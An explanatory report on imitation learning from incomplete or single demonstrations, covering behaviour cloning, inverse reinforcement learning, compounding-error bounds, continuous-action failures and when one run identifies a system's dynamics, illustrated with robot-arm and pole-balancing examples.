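# Imitation from incomplete demonstrations: learning a policy or reward from part of an expert's run or from a single run

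## What can be missing from a demonstration

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acquires a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*). Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to program. One of its earliest successes was ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a vehicle from camera images at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*). Many current robot policies turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and usually learn from hundreds of recorded runs or more. Often the available record is much poorer, and may break off early, lack the motor commands, or be the only recording of the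 task.

When a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf, the state $s_t$ is everything about the scene at time $t$ that affects what happens next, such as the joint angles, the cup's position and whether the gripper is closed. The action $a_t$ is the command sent to the motors. The dynamics, $T(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward $r(s,a)$ scores every step. It might be positive once the cup stands on the shelf, slightly negative for each second spent and strongly negative for a breakage. Much of the theory assumes that the expert maximises the return, the sum of rewards over the run, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

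An episode is one attempt from start to end, and its states and actions form a run, or trajectory, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$. A demonstration is all or part of an expert's run. Teleoperation is a common way to record one. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes it as a person controlling the robot directly while a computer stores each state with the command that followed. Even a demonstration that includes every state and action does not include the reward.

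### What the recording leaves out

A log can begin late or stop early. If the cup log begins with the cup already in the gripper, it contains no example of the reach or the grasp, so a robot that starts with an empty gripper has no demonstration of how to get to the recorded part of the task. If the log stops with the cup ten centimetres short of the shelf, it doesn't show the goal, because the person could have been about to set the cup down or hand it to somebody.

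Zhang, Marić and Calinon (2026), in *Spacetime Splines for Adaptive Robot Motions*, work with recordings that start and stop partway through a longer motion. They number the full path from 0 to 1 and estimate the interval $[a, b]$ that each fragment covers. In simulated tests on handwriting shapes, with seven recordings per shape, their estimates of the endpoints were off by 0.035 on average. A simpler method that aligns every fragment with one clean reference came within 0.006. Both results depend on having a complete recording of the same motion. A single truncated recording doesn't show where on the path it belongs or how much of the motion is missing.

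When the middle of a run is missing, it is usually because something blocked the view. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, had a robot learn to sort onions by watching a person on a processing line, where other workers can get between the camera and the expert. They write the full run as $X = Y \cup Z$, where $Y$ is visible and $Z$ is hidden, and assume the learner knows which steps are hidden, since a blocked view is easy to detect. In *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the learner is a robot that sees other robots completely within a limited field of observation and not at all outside it. Such gaps recur in the same places rather than at random, so any average over the visible steps leaves those places out.

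A demonstration recorded as ordinary video doesn't include actions. The experiments in *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026) use footage from one fixed camera of a person doing each table-top task once, with no robot demonstrations. The footage shows where the objects went, but not which commands would make a robot arm, with different joints and a different hand, move them there.

A demonstration can also have gaps scattered through it. In first-person video, software estimates hand motion from the images, and it fails when a hand is out of sight or the tracking breaks. *Learning from Incomplete Actions* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such failures last. Gaps of up to half a second made up 76.3% of all gaps but only 33.1% of the lost time, while gaps of more than two seconds made up 2.4% of the gaps and 19.2% of the lost time. The hand's positions before and after a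 gap give its total displacement but not the individual steps. For example, steps of 1 and 1 add up to 2, and so do steps of 3 and −1. In three dimensions, a gap of 13 steps has 39 unknown displacements and three equations, which leaves 36 degrees of freedom. The moment when the gripper closed is also unknown.

Where a gap falls can matter more than its size. Mei and colleagues trained policies on 339 demonstrations from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, and in one condition skipped the steps that lacked actions. The policy succeeded in 88.9% of trials when 30% of the actions were missing in scattered gaps of 1.2 seconds, but in 51.8% when 28.2% were missing, all from the grasp and the lift. Each figure comes from a single training run, but two runs with scattered gaps averaged 87.9%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

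A recording can include every moment and every action and still lack part of the state. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) deliberately created this problem in a task that required picking up a block with the correct arm. Operators chose an arm when they could see the block but the robot's camera could not. A policy trained on these recordings chose the correct arm 50% of the time, which is chance, and completed the task in 33% of trials. Results were similar (53% and 40%) when the block was also hidden from the operators but they still chose an arm before it came into view. When operators first searched for the block with the robot's own cameras, the policy chose the correct arm 100% of the time and completed the task in 60% of trials. The faulty recordings give no sign that information is missing, and the operator's choice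 looks arbitrary because its cause was not recorded.

With only one run, the learner has nothing to compare it with, so it cannot separate what the task requires from what the expert happened to do. If the arm swings wide on its way to the shelf, there may have been an obstacle, or the operator may have been clumsy, and policies copy the swing in either case. When the Maniformer team mixed needless detours into the training data, the resulting policies kept about 90% of the extra path length, even though each had a hundred demonstrations, at least twenty of them clean. A demonstration can also lack more than one thing, as in *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor*, where the videos include neither the actions nor a second run of the same task.

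In the extreme case, the demonstration is a single state. Suppose a household robot is switched on for the first time and sees six cups upright on a shelf with their handles to the right. It sees only how someone's earlier behaviour left the kitchen, with no record of the actions, the transitions or the order of events.

### How programs imitate

Behaviour cloning treats the recording as a set of worked examples. The program adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy until the policy gives high probability to the action that the expert took in each of the $M$ recorded states:

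$$\min_\theta \; -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j).$$

For continuous commands, such as joint velocities, Santana instead uses the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions. The method needs no reward, model of the dynamics or practice. The sum includes only steps with a recorded action, so a video without actions leaves nothing to minimize. The objective also omits states outside the recording, so small errors can compound once the robot drifts off the demonstrated path.

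Inverse reinforcement learning asks why the expert acts as it does, in the phrasing of Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, where direct imitation asks how. The program looks for a reward that explains the recorded behaviour and then finds a policy by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error towards that reward. In the Bayesian version on which Suresh and Doshi build, the objective is

$$R^* = \arg\max_R \; \big[\log P(X \mid R) + \log P(R)\big],$$

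where $P(R)$ expresses which rewards are plausible beforehand. To compute $P(X \mid R)$, they assume that the expert picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a;R)}$. Here $Q$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a larger $\beta$ means an expert who picks the best action more consistently. When part of the run is hidden, they sum the probability over every way of completing it. All of this requires the dynamics, and since many rewards explain the same behaviour, the data alone do not single one out.

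Distribution matching compares how often the learner and the expert visit each state and take each action there. For a policy $\pi$ this frequency is

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi),$$

and the learner minimises a measure of the difference between its own frequencies and those of the expert, for instance the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(\mu^\pi \,\|\, \mu^E)$. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, show how this turns into a reinforcement learning problem. One trains a classifier $c(s,a)$ to tell the expert's steps from the learner's and pays the learner a reward of $\log c - \log(1-c)$, which is positive wherever the classifier takes the learner's step for the expert's. If the actions are missing, the program can compare states, or pairs of successive states. A missing stretch of time does more harm.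 The classifier will mark down any state that the camera failed to catch, and for a log that stops early those states include the cup on the shelf.

Surveys classify this last approach differently. In 2018, Osa and colleagues divided the field into behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning, and placed the best-known classifier method, generative adversarial imitation learning, under the latter. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis grouped it with behaviour cloning because both learn from recordings that contain the expert's actions as well as the states. This report treats the classifier approach separately because a gap in the record affects it differently from the other two.

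### Forward, backward and inverse dynamics models

Many methods for repairing an incomplete run use a learned model of single steps. Suppose the gripper holds the cup 10 centimetres below the edge of the shelf ($s$), the arm moves up 12 centimetres ($a$), and the cup ends 2 centimetres above the edge ($s'$). A program can learn to predict any part of this transition from the other two.

| Model | Input | Output | The cup |
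|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | $s, a$ | $s'$ | It is 10 cm below the edge and the arm moves up 12 cm. Where is it next? |
| Inverse dynamics | $s, s'$ | $a$ | It was 10 cm below the edge and is now 2 cm above. What did the arm do? |
| Backward | $s'$ | $s, a$ | It is 2 cm above the edge. Where was it before, and what did the arm do? |

The backward question has the most answers. The cup may have come up from below, in from the side or down from above, and which past the model favours depends on its training data. By Bayes' rule,

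$$p(s,a \mid s') \propto T(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a),$$

where $\rho(s,a)$ is how often the data contain action $a$ in state $s$. A backward model therefore mixes the physics of the arm with the habits of whoever collected the data. An inverse dynamics model does the same in a milder form, whenever two different actions produce the same change. A forward model estimates $T$ alone, so the habits of the data collector affect where it is accurate but not what it is trying to predict.

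Papers do not use these names consistently. "Inverse model" may mean an inverse dynamics model or a backward model, and backward models are also called reverse, predecessor or inverse environment models. It is safer to check a model's inputs and outputs than to rely on its name.

### Measuring success

Where the experimenter knows the true reward, as in a simulator, the natural measure is the learner's return relative to the expert's. A common scale puts a random policy at 0 and the expert at 1. Suresh and Doshi use the inverse learning error,

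$$\mathrm{ILE} = \sum_{s} \big| V^{\pi_E}(s) - V^{\pi_L}(s) \big|,$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the true reward, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\pi_L$ the learner's. An error of zero means that the learner does as well as the expert from every state, even if it goes about the task differently. On a physical robot the true reward is seldom available, and researchers count successes. Either the cup stands on the shelf or it does not.

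When a robot learns from a single run, success from the demonstrated start doesn't show whether it has learned a policy or is only replaying the recording. If the arm and the cup begin exactly where they did in the recording, and the same commands have nearly the same effects, the robot can succeed by repeating the commands in order without using its cameras. Some methods come close to this. *POIL* (2026) describes one-shot techniques that adapt the demonstrated motion to a new object and then replay it open-loop, without correcting deviations along the way.

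A policy can't use that shortcut from a start the expert never showed, and scores drop sharply even for policies trained on plenty of data. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) provides variations on LIBERO that change seven factors, including the arm's initial position. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy that succeeded in 96.75% of the standard LIBERO trials succeeded in only 60.77% of 1,550 variants with a changed initial robot state. It still succeeded in 94.92% of variants with new lighting, so it was not fragile in general. The variants differ in difficulty and each ran only once, so the comparison between factors is rough. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes scores above 90% on the standard tasks largely to rote memorisation. That seems too strong for a policy that still succeeds from about three in five altered starts, but a learner with a single run has much less to keep it from memorising.

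A report of success from new starts should also state how far they were from the demonstrated one. The trials in *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* began with the objects within 8 centimetres of their places in the demonstration. In *ReGIL*, Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) varied both the robot's initial pose and the target's position, and report over 75% success on three physical tasks after one demonstration and less than an hour of practice. For the cup, 75% success from starts across the whole table could well be a better result than 95% from starts within a hand's breadth of the recorded one.

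## Copying a single run and where the copy fails

The simplest way to use a single run is to replay its commands open-loop. This reproduces the run exactly if the starting state is the same, the same command in the same state always has the same effect, and nothing disturbs the motion.

How much deviation replay tolerates depends on the dynamics. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the replayed state and the recorded state at step $t$. In a linear system with one state variable, the commands cancel out because they are the same in both runs, which leaves

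$$d_{t+1} = \lambda\, d_t .$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, as for a ball settling in a bowl, a difference of 1 centimetre shrinks to about 1 millimetre in ten steps. With $\lambda = 1.2$, as for a pole balanced on end, it grows to 6.2 centimetres. With $\lambda = 1$, the difference stays the same. If a cup stands 3 centimetres to the left of its recorded place, the arm repeats its motion perfectly and the gripper closes 3 centimetres away from the cup.

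Copying the expert more exactly does not remove these differences. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, point out that outside disturbances, errors in the model of the system and uncertainty about the starting state all push a robot away from the demonstrated states, even if its policy matches the expert's perfectly. To correct for them, the robot has to respond to its current state. A cloned policy takes that state as input, but a single run gives it examples along only one path.

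### How errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action 1% of the time on the demonstrated path, independently at each step. Over 100 steps it stays on the path with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so it leaves the path in almost two runs out of three despite its 99% accuracy. Supervised learning usually assumes that test examples come independently from the same source as the training examples. Imitation violates this assumption because the policy's actions determine which states it meets next (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). The resulting mismatch between the demonstrated states and the states the learner meets is called covariate shift.

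The classical bound on the damage comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let a run have $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability, averaged over the steps, that the learner's action differs from the expert's in a state that the expert visits. Until they first disagree, the learner and the expert follow the same path. The probability that they disagree at least once is at most the sum of the probabilities for the single steps, which is $H\varepsilon$. A run with a disagreement costs at most the whole reward, $H$. Therefore

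$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_L) \;\le\; H\varepsilon \cdot H \;=\; \varepsilon H^2 .$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal calculation that shows where the square comes from. If the learner is lost for good after its first error, and makes that error at step $t$, it forfeits the remaining $H - t + 1$ steps. The expected loss is then

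$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1).$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ this comes to 4.9 points out of 100 when the run has 100 steps, and 18.8 out of 200 when it has 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because a longer run has more steps where an error can occur and more reward to lose after one. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the sum is 37, but the bound $\varepsilon H^2$ is uninformative because it equals the entire reward, 100.

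The bound assumes that the learner never recovers from a mistake. In practice, a robot that reaches for the cup slightly too late may still pick it up. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes a standard measure of recoverability, which is the most reward the learner can lose from one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When that loss is small, an algorithm called DAgger can reduce the dependence on $H$ from quadratic to linear. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. This requires an expert who is available to answer, so DAgger can't be used when the learner has only a recording.

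### How many runs a guarantee needs

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes $\varepsilon$ as given. Rajaraman and colleagues worked out how small it can be after $N$ runs, for tasks with a finite set of $|S|$ states, unknown dynamics and a separate rule for each time step. In the simplest case the expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. A clone then errs only in states that no run visited at that step, and on average those states have a combined probability of at most about $|S|/N$. Substituting this for $\varepsilon$ gives

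$$J(\pi_E) - \mathbb{E}[J(\pi_L)] \;\lesssim\; \min\left\{H,\; \frac{|S|H^2}{N}\right\},$$

where $\lesssim$ ignores constant factors. With 50 states and 100 steps, a guarantee of losing less than a tenth of the reward takes around 50,000 runs. With $N = 1$ the minimum is $H$, so the guarantee is empty.

In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it can query the expert during $N$ episodes of its own. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this by constructing tasks that exploit the states the expert never visited. In those states, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where each action leads, and a wrong guess loses as much reward as possible. Knowing the dynamics exactly improves the guarantee for large $N$, but at $N = 1$ the guarantee is still $H$. Their algorithm for known dynamics also has to split the demonstrations into two halves,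 which it can't do with one run.

On ordinary tasks, a clone can do much better than Ross and Bagnell's worst-case bound. They showed that the bound was tight with an example in which the learner errs at a fixed rate by construction, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a clone trained on one run loses nothing on that example. The same is true whenever the start is fixed and the dynamics and the expert are deterministic, because one run then visits every state that the expert will ever visit. Replay works under the same conditions. If the cup is instead equally likely to stand in any of 20 places, one run covers only one place, and a learner that treats the places as unrelated has no relevant demonstration in 19 out of 20 trials on average.

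Foster and colleagues found that the dependence on the horizon can disappear. They study cloning with the log-probability objective given earlier, called the logarithmic loss. They assume that the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies, that the expert's policy is one of them and is deterministic, and that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

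$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_L) \;\le\; 8 R_{\max}\, \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The improvement comes from treating each run as a unit. The learner loses at most $R_{\max}$ times the probability that it disagrees with the expert anywhere in a run. The classical argument bounds that probability by adding up $H$ separate errors. The logarithmic loss, summed over a run, measures how probable the policy makes the whole sequence of recorded actions, so minimising it directly controls the probability of any disagreement. That probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, because both are in the same states until they first disagree.

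This is consistent with the $H^2$ of Rajaraman and colleagues, because $H$ can still enter through $R_{\max}$ and $\Pi$. If every step earns up to one point, $R_{\max} = H$. If every step also has its own rule, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$, and the product grows as $H^2$. One factor of $H$ disappears if the policy uses the same rule at every step, as most neural networks do, and the other disappears if the task gives a single point for finishing. Sharing a rule makes a considerable difference with one run, since a shared rule gets $H$ examples while separate rules get one each.

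Even so, a bound without $H$ does not guarantee that one run is enough. With only two candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the factor $8\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)$ is about 35, so the bound exceeds the entire reward until there are 36 runs. The constant may be larger than necessary, but Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound. On one task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, any algorithm loses at least a constant times $H/N$, although no single mistake reduces the reward by more than one point. A longer recording does not necessarily help either, because the steps of a run depend on one another, and a thousand of them may carry little more information about the expert than the first few.

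The assumption that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy can fail when a demonstration is incomplete. For example, no policy that reads only the camera images can reproduce the operators' choice of arm in the faulty block-picking recordings described earlier. If even the best policy in $\Pi$ disagrees with the expert at some rate, the standard guarantee for cloning multiplies that rate by $R_{\max}H$, so the bound depends on the horizon again. Assuming a deterministic expert is also an idealisation. For experts who vary their actions at random, the loss may shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

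Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by giving the learner the same network architecture as the expert, so that a perfect copy was possible. The loss did not grow with the horizon in a simulated walking task or in the Atari game Beamrider, with rewards scaled so that the expert's total stayed the same. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complicated expert.

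### When actions are continuous

Counting disagreements makes little sense for most robot commands because they are real numbers. A policy that commands 0.4999 metres per second where the expert commanded 0.5 disagrees at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. They prove that a learner can predict such a function to within about $1/N$ from $N$ exact samples, but that in the worst case its predictions are exactly right with probability zero. The disagreement rate is then $\varepsilon = 1$, and bounds that rely on counting disagreements give no useful guarantee. A useful bound has to account for how large the errors are and how much they grow.

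They can grow exponentially, even in systems where replay would be safe. Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems that forget disturbances exponentially fast, both when left alone and when the expert controls them. The learner does not know the dynamics. Its policy has to be smooth, and any randomness in it must not depend on the state. They construct a family of tasks on which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's own states to some small $e_N$, yet for every learning algorithm there is a task in the family where the error in execution is at least

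$$C \min\{1.05^H e_N,\; b\},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $b$ depends on how smooth the policy has to be. Over 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 130. The result applies to any method that uses only the recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice.

The core of the construction fits into two state variables, $x$ and $y$, with commands $u$ and $v$. For one choice of its parameter, the two possible systems are

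$$\text{A:}\quad x' = 1.5x + 0.75y + u, \qquad y' = -0.75x + v,$$
$$\text{B:}\quad x' = -0.875x + 0.75y + u, \qquad y' = v.$$

Without commands, both systems settle at zero. Each system has its own expert, whose commands bring the state to zero in one step. If each recording starts at $x = 0$, $y = 1$, both experts command $u = -0.75$ and $v = 0$, and both systems go to zero and stay there. The two recordings are therefore identical, and neither contains a response to a change in $x$.

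A linear clone copies the response to $y$ but has to guess the response to $x$, so its command is $u = ax - 0.75y$, where $a$ is the guess. After a small push, $x$ is multiplied at every step by $1.5 + a$ in system A and by $-0.875 + a$ in system B. The best compromise is $a = -0.3125$, which makes the factors $1.1875$ and $-1.1875$, so a push of 1 millimetre becomes 31 millimetres after 20 steps in either system. Sending no commands would have been safe. In system A, a growing $x$ changes $y$, which then pulls $x$ back, but the clone cancels that pull because the expert did.

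This example does not contradict the theorem of Foster and colleagues, because the theorem requires a small probability of any disagreement, which a continuous policy cannot achieve in general. Error did not grow with the horizon in their walking task, which had continuous actions, so exponential error is a risk rather than the normal outcome. The outlook is worse for systems that are unstable when left alone, where Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound on error that grows as $2^H$, up to a ceiling, for every kind of policy, provided the system has enough state variables.

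For systems that are stable by themselves, the form of the policy matters. In simulations on a constructed example, an ordinary clone's execution error rose during training while its error on held-out expert data fell, and random commands did better than any learned policy. Action chunking, which sends commands in blocks of several steps without checking the state in between, avoided the exponential growth in error. Each block acts as a short replay, so it benefits from the system's own stability. By the same reasoning, long blocks should be a poor choice for balancing a pole, which is not stable by itself.

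Better coverage also helps. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's control is stabilising and its states at each step are spread smoothly over a region. A single run follows only one path through that region. *A Model-Based Approach to Imitation Learning through Multi-Step Predictions* (Balim, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does obtain a guarantee from one run, but under much stronger assumptions: the system is linear and known, the expert's command is a fixed matrix times the state, and the run keeps moving in every direction of the state space. The error in the estimated matrix then shrinks with the square root of the run's length, down to a floor set by sensor noise. A skilled expert can easily violate the last condition, because once it has brought the system to rest, further recording adds almost nothing.

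### Reacting or following a script

A clone that reproduces every recorded action may still not have learned the expert's policy. The probability of a recording depends only on what the expert does in the states it visits. So, as Rajaraman and colleagues note, all deterministic policies that agree with the recording in those states explain it equally well, and maximum likelihood gives no reason to prefer one of them.

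For example, let $x_t$ be the distance in centimetres between the cup and its place on the shelf, and let each command $a_t$ change it directly, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t$. The recording shows distances of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, with commands of −8, −4, −2 and −1. The expert may be looking at the remaining distance and halving it, so that $a_t = -x_t/2$, or following a script of −8, −4, −2 and −1 without looking. Both explanations fit the recording with zero error. Now suppose someone bumps the arm during the first move and leaves the cup 2 centimetres too far away.

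| Step | Recorded distance | Reacting, after the bump | Script, after the bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 3 |

After the bump, the reacting policy halves the extra distance at every step, while the script never reduces it. If the policy's input includes its own previous command, the recording also fits a third explanation, that each command is half the one before. A policy that follows this rule looks responsive because it takes an input at every step, but after the bump it issues the same commands as the script. Neither a larger network nor a second undisturbed recording from the same start would show which explanation is correct.

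A policy that reacts only to the visible state can fail when the right action depends partly on elapsed time. If someone stirs a pot for thirty seconds, the pot may look the same after five seconds as after twenty-five, so the policy would have no basis for deciding when to stop.

A single run also does not show how likely the expert was to make each choice. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the example of a car at a crossroads, where the recording shows which way the driver turned but not the probability of each turn. If the driver turned right, one visit to the crossroads is not enough to tell whether the driver always turns right or does so 80% of the time.

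A disturbance within the recording can rule out the script, as it does if the log shows the cup at 10 centimetres followed by a command of −5. A slightly untidy run can therefore be more useful than a perfect one, if the disturbances are large enough to stand out from the sensor noise. Someone still planning the recording can create them deliberately. Balim and colleagues cite DART, a method that adds random noise while the expert demonstrates.

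If the recording already exists and was made without disturbances, the missing information must come from another source, such as backward rollouts that lead into the recorded path or practice on the robot itself. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner who knew the dynamics could rule out every policy that makes the system unstable, and so avoid the exponential growth in error. In the cup example, the learner could also use the dynamics to calculate that the script leaves the cup 2 centimetres further from its place than in the recording, but whether that counts as a failure depends on the expert's goal.

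## What one run reveals about the dynamics

Each step of a recording with states and actions shows what followed one action in one state, which gives the learner some information about the dynamics. To recover from a bump or pursue a different goal, the learner also has to know what other actions would have done. An expert who always takes the same action in a given state never tries the others there, so even a long, noise-free recording can leave their effects unknown.

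### When the expert never varies

Let $x$ be the tilt of a pole balanced on end, in degrees, and let a command $u$ change it according to

$$x' = ax + bu, \qquad a = 1.2,\; b = 1.$$

Without a command, the tilt grows by 20% at every step. The expert always sends $u = -0.7x$, so a recording that starts at 10 degrees shows tilts of 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, with commands of −7, −3.5 and −1.75.

Now suppose a learner knows the form of the equation but not $a$ and $b$. Substituting the expert's rule gives $x' = (a - 0.7b)x$, and since the tilt halves each time, $a - 0.7b = 0.5$. Every further step gives the same equation, which isn't enough to determine two unknowns. The pair $a = -0.2$, $b = -1$ fits the recording as well as the true pair does, although it implies that commands push the pole the opposite way.

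The mistake shows when the learner acts on it. In each row of the table, the learner assumes a pair of values that fits the run, starts with the pole at 10 degrees, and sends the command that should bring it upright in one step. The first row uses the true values.

| Assumed $a$ | Assumed $b$ | Predicted tilt after the expert's −7 | Predicted tilt after no command | Learner's command | Real tilt afterwards |
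|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 5 | 12 | −12 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −1 | 5 | −2 | −2 | 10 |
| 0.675 | 0.25 | 5 | 6.75 | −27 | −15 |

With the second pair, the learner's rule is $u = -0.2x$, which exactly cancels the natural growth of the tilt, so the pole stays at 10 degrees. With the third pair, the pole swings to the other side and the tilt grows by half at every step.

One command that departs from the expert's rule resolves the ambiguity. If the departure is $e = u + 0.7x$, then $x' = 0.5x + be$, so any step with $e \neq 0$ determines $b$. For example, if the expert once sends no command when the tilt is 10 degrees, the next tilt is 12 degrees for $b = 1$ and −2 degrees for $b = -1$.

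Without such a step, the learner can still copy the expert safely, because the expert's rule halves the tilt under every pair that fits. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023) studies this distinction by asking which conclusions hold for every system consistent with the data. One of its examples is an unstable system with two state variables and a recording of three states and two commands. Infinitely many systems fit the recording, but only one linear rule stabilises them all, and it reproduces both recorded commands. Likewise, the expert's rule is the only linear rule certain to stabilise the pole. Under any other rule $u = kx$, the next tilt is $(0.5 + b(k + 0.7))x$, and because any value of $b$ is consistent with the recording, some system that fits it will be unstable.

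Control engineers call this problem closed-loop identification, because the controller's response to the state closes a loop between state and command. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example with two process parameters, $A$ and $\tau$. The data determine both when the commands don't depend on the process. When a controller with an unknown setting $K$ issues the commands, the data still determine $\tau$ but can't separate $A$ from $K$.

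### When one run is enough

For a linear system with $n$ state variables and $m$ commands, van Waarde and colleagues give an exact test. Put the recorded states into the columns of a matrix $X_-$, leaving out the last state, and the commands into the columns of $U_-$. If there is no noise, the recording determines the dynamics if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix} X_- \\ U_- \end{bmatrix} = n + m.$$

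The recorded combinations of state and command must therefore vary in $n + m$ independent directions. If the expert follows a linear rule $u = Kx$, the commands add no new directions to those of the states, so the rank is at most $n$ however long the recording is.

Knowing part of the dynamics lowers the requirement. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) shows that if the effect of the commands is known, only the states need to vary, with rank $n$. For the pole, knowing that $b = 1$ gives $a = 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2$. Someone with a single recording of a robot may be able to use this, because the effect of a motor command is often in the manufacturer's documentation or easy to test without attempting the task.

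A slow expert can also reveal more than a fast one. Suppose the expert reacts to the tilt one step late, $u_t = -0.7x_{t-1}$, and the pole was at 10 degrees both now and one step earlier. The command is −7 and the tilt falls to 5. The expert is still reacting to 10 degrees, so the next command is also −7, and the tilt goes to −1. These two steps give $10a - 7b = 5$ and $5a - 7b = -1$, so $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) gives the general condition for a class of linear models with noise. If the controller's delay or complexity is high enough relative to the system's, the system can be identified without adding any signal to the commands. Otherwise, adding a sufficiently varied signal always works. People have a reaction time, so a teleoperated run may well be more informative than one from an ideal controller.

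Someone who is still planning the recording can choose commands that guarantee the rank condition in advance. The condition on the commands is persistent excitation. For a single command, a sequence is persistently exciting of order 2 if the rows of

$$\begin{bmatrix} u_0 & u_1 & \cdots & u_{T-2} \\ u_1 & u_2 & \cdots & u_{T-1} \end{bmatrix}$$

are linearly independent, and order $k$ requires the same of $k$ shifted rows. The expert's commands of −7, −3.5 and −1.75 fail at order 2 because the second row is half the first. Replacing the last command by 0 is enough to pass. By a result known as Willems's fundamental lemma, commands that are persistently exciting of order $n + 1$ guarantee the rank condition for any controllable system, meaning one that suitable commands can take from any state to any other. With order $n + L$, every possible run of $L$ steps is a weighted sum of $L$-step stretches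 of the recording, so a learner can predict new runs without ever calculating $a$ and $b$.

With seven state variables and seven commands, the rank condition needs at least 14 steps, but the persistent excitation of order 8 that guarantees it needs at least 63. *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021) shows that a lower order can suffice when the matrix $A$ has a simple structure. For example, if each of seven joint angles keeps its value until its own command changes it, order 2 is enough, which takes 15 steps. *A note on input signal generators* (2026) relaxes the condition for systems with one input and one output.

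Passing a rank test helps little if the variation in the data is smaller than the noise. For the pole, an error of 0.1 degrees in measuring $x'$ causes an error of $0.1/|e|$ in $b$. When the departure $|e|$ is 7, the error in $b$ is about 0.01, but when the departure is 0.1, the error is 1, as large as $b$ itself. *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications* (Berberich, Iannelli and colleagues, 2022) replaces the yes-or-no test with a lower bound on how strongly the data vary. Data from ordinary operation often vary too little, as *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) points out. It combines several runs that together vary enough, which someone with a single run can't do.

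All of these results depend on linearity, which lets a learner infer a command's effect at one tilt from its effect at another. If a system instead has a finite set of states with unrelated dynamics, a run reveals the dynamics only if it includes every action in every state, with repeats if the outcomes are random. An expert's run does not cover all of these actions, though a long run of random actions eventually does.

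### What the expert's choices add

A skilled expert has a reason for avoiding other actions, so the expert's choice is evidence about what those actions would do. Under the pair $a = -0.2$, $b = -1$, a pole left alone at 10 degrees would go to −2, whereas the expert's command takes it to 5. An expert who wants the pole upright would not exert effort to make the tilt worse, so the learner can discard this pair without an experiment.

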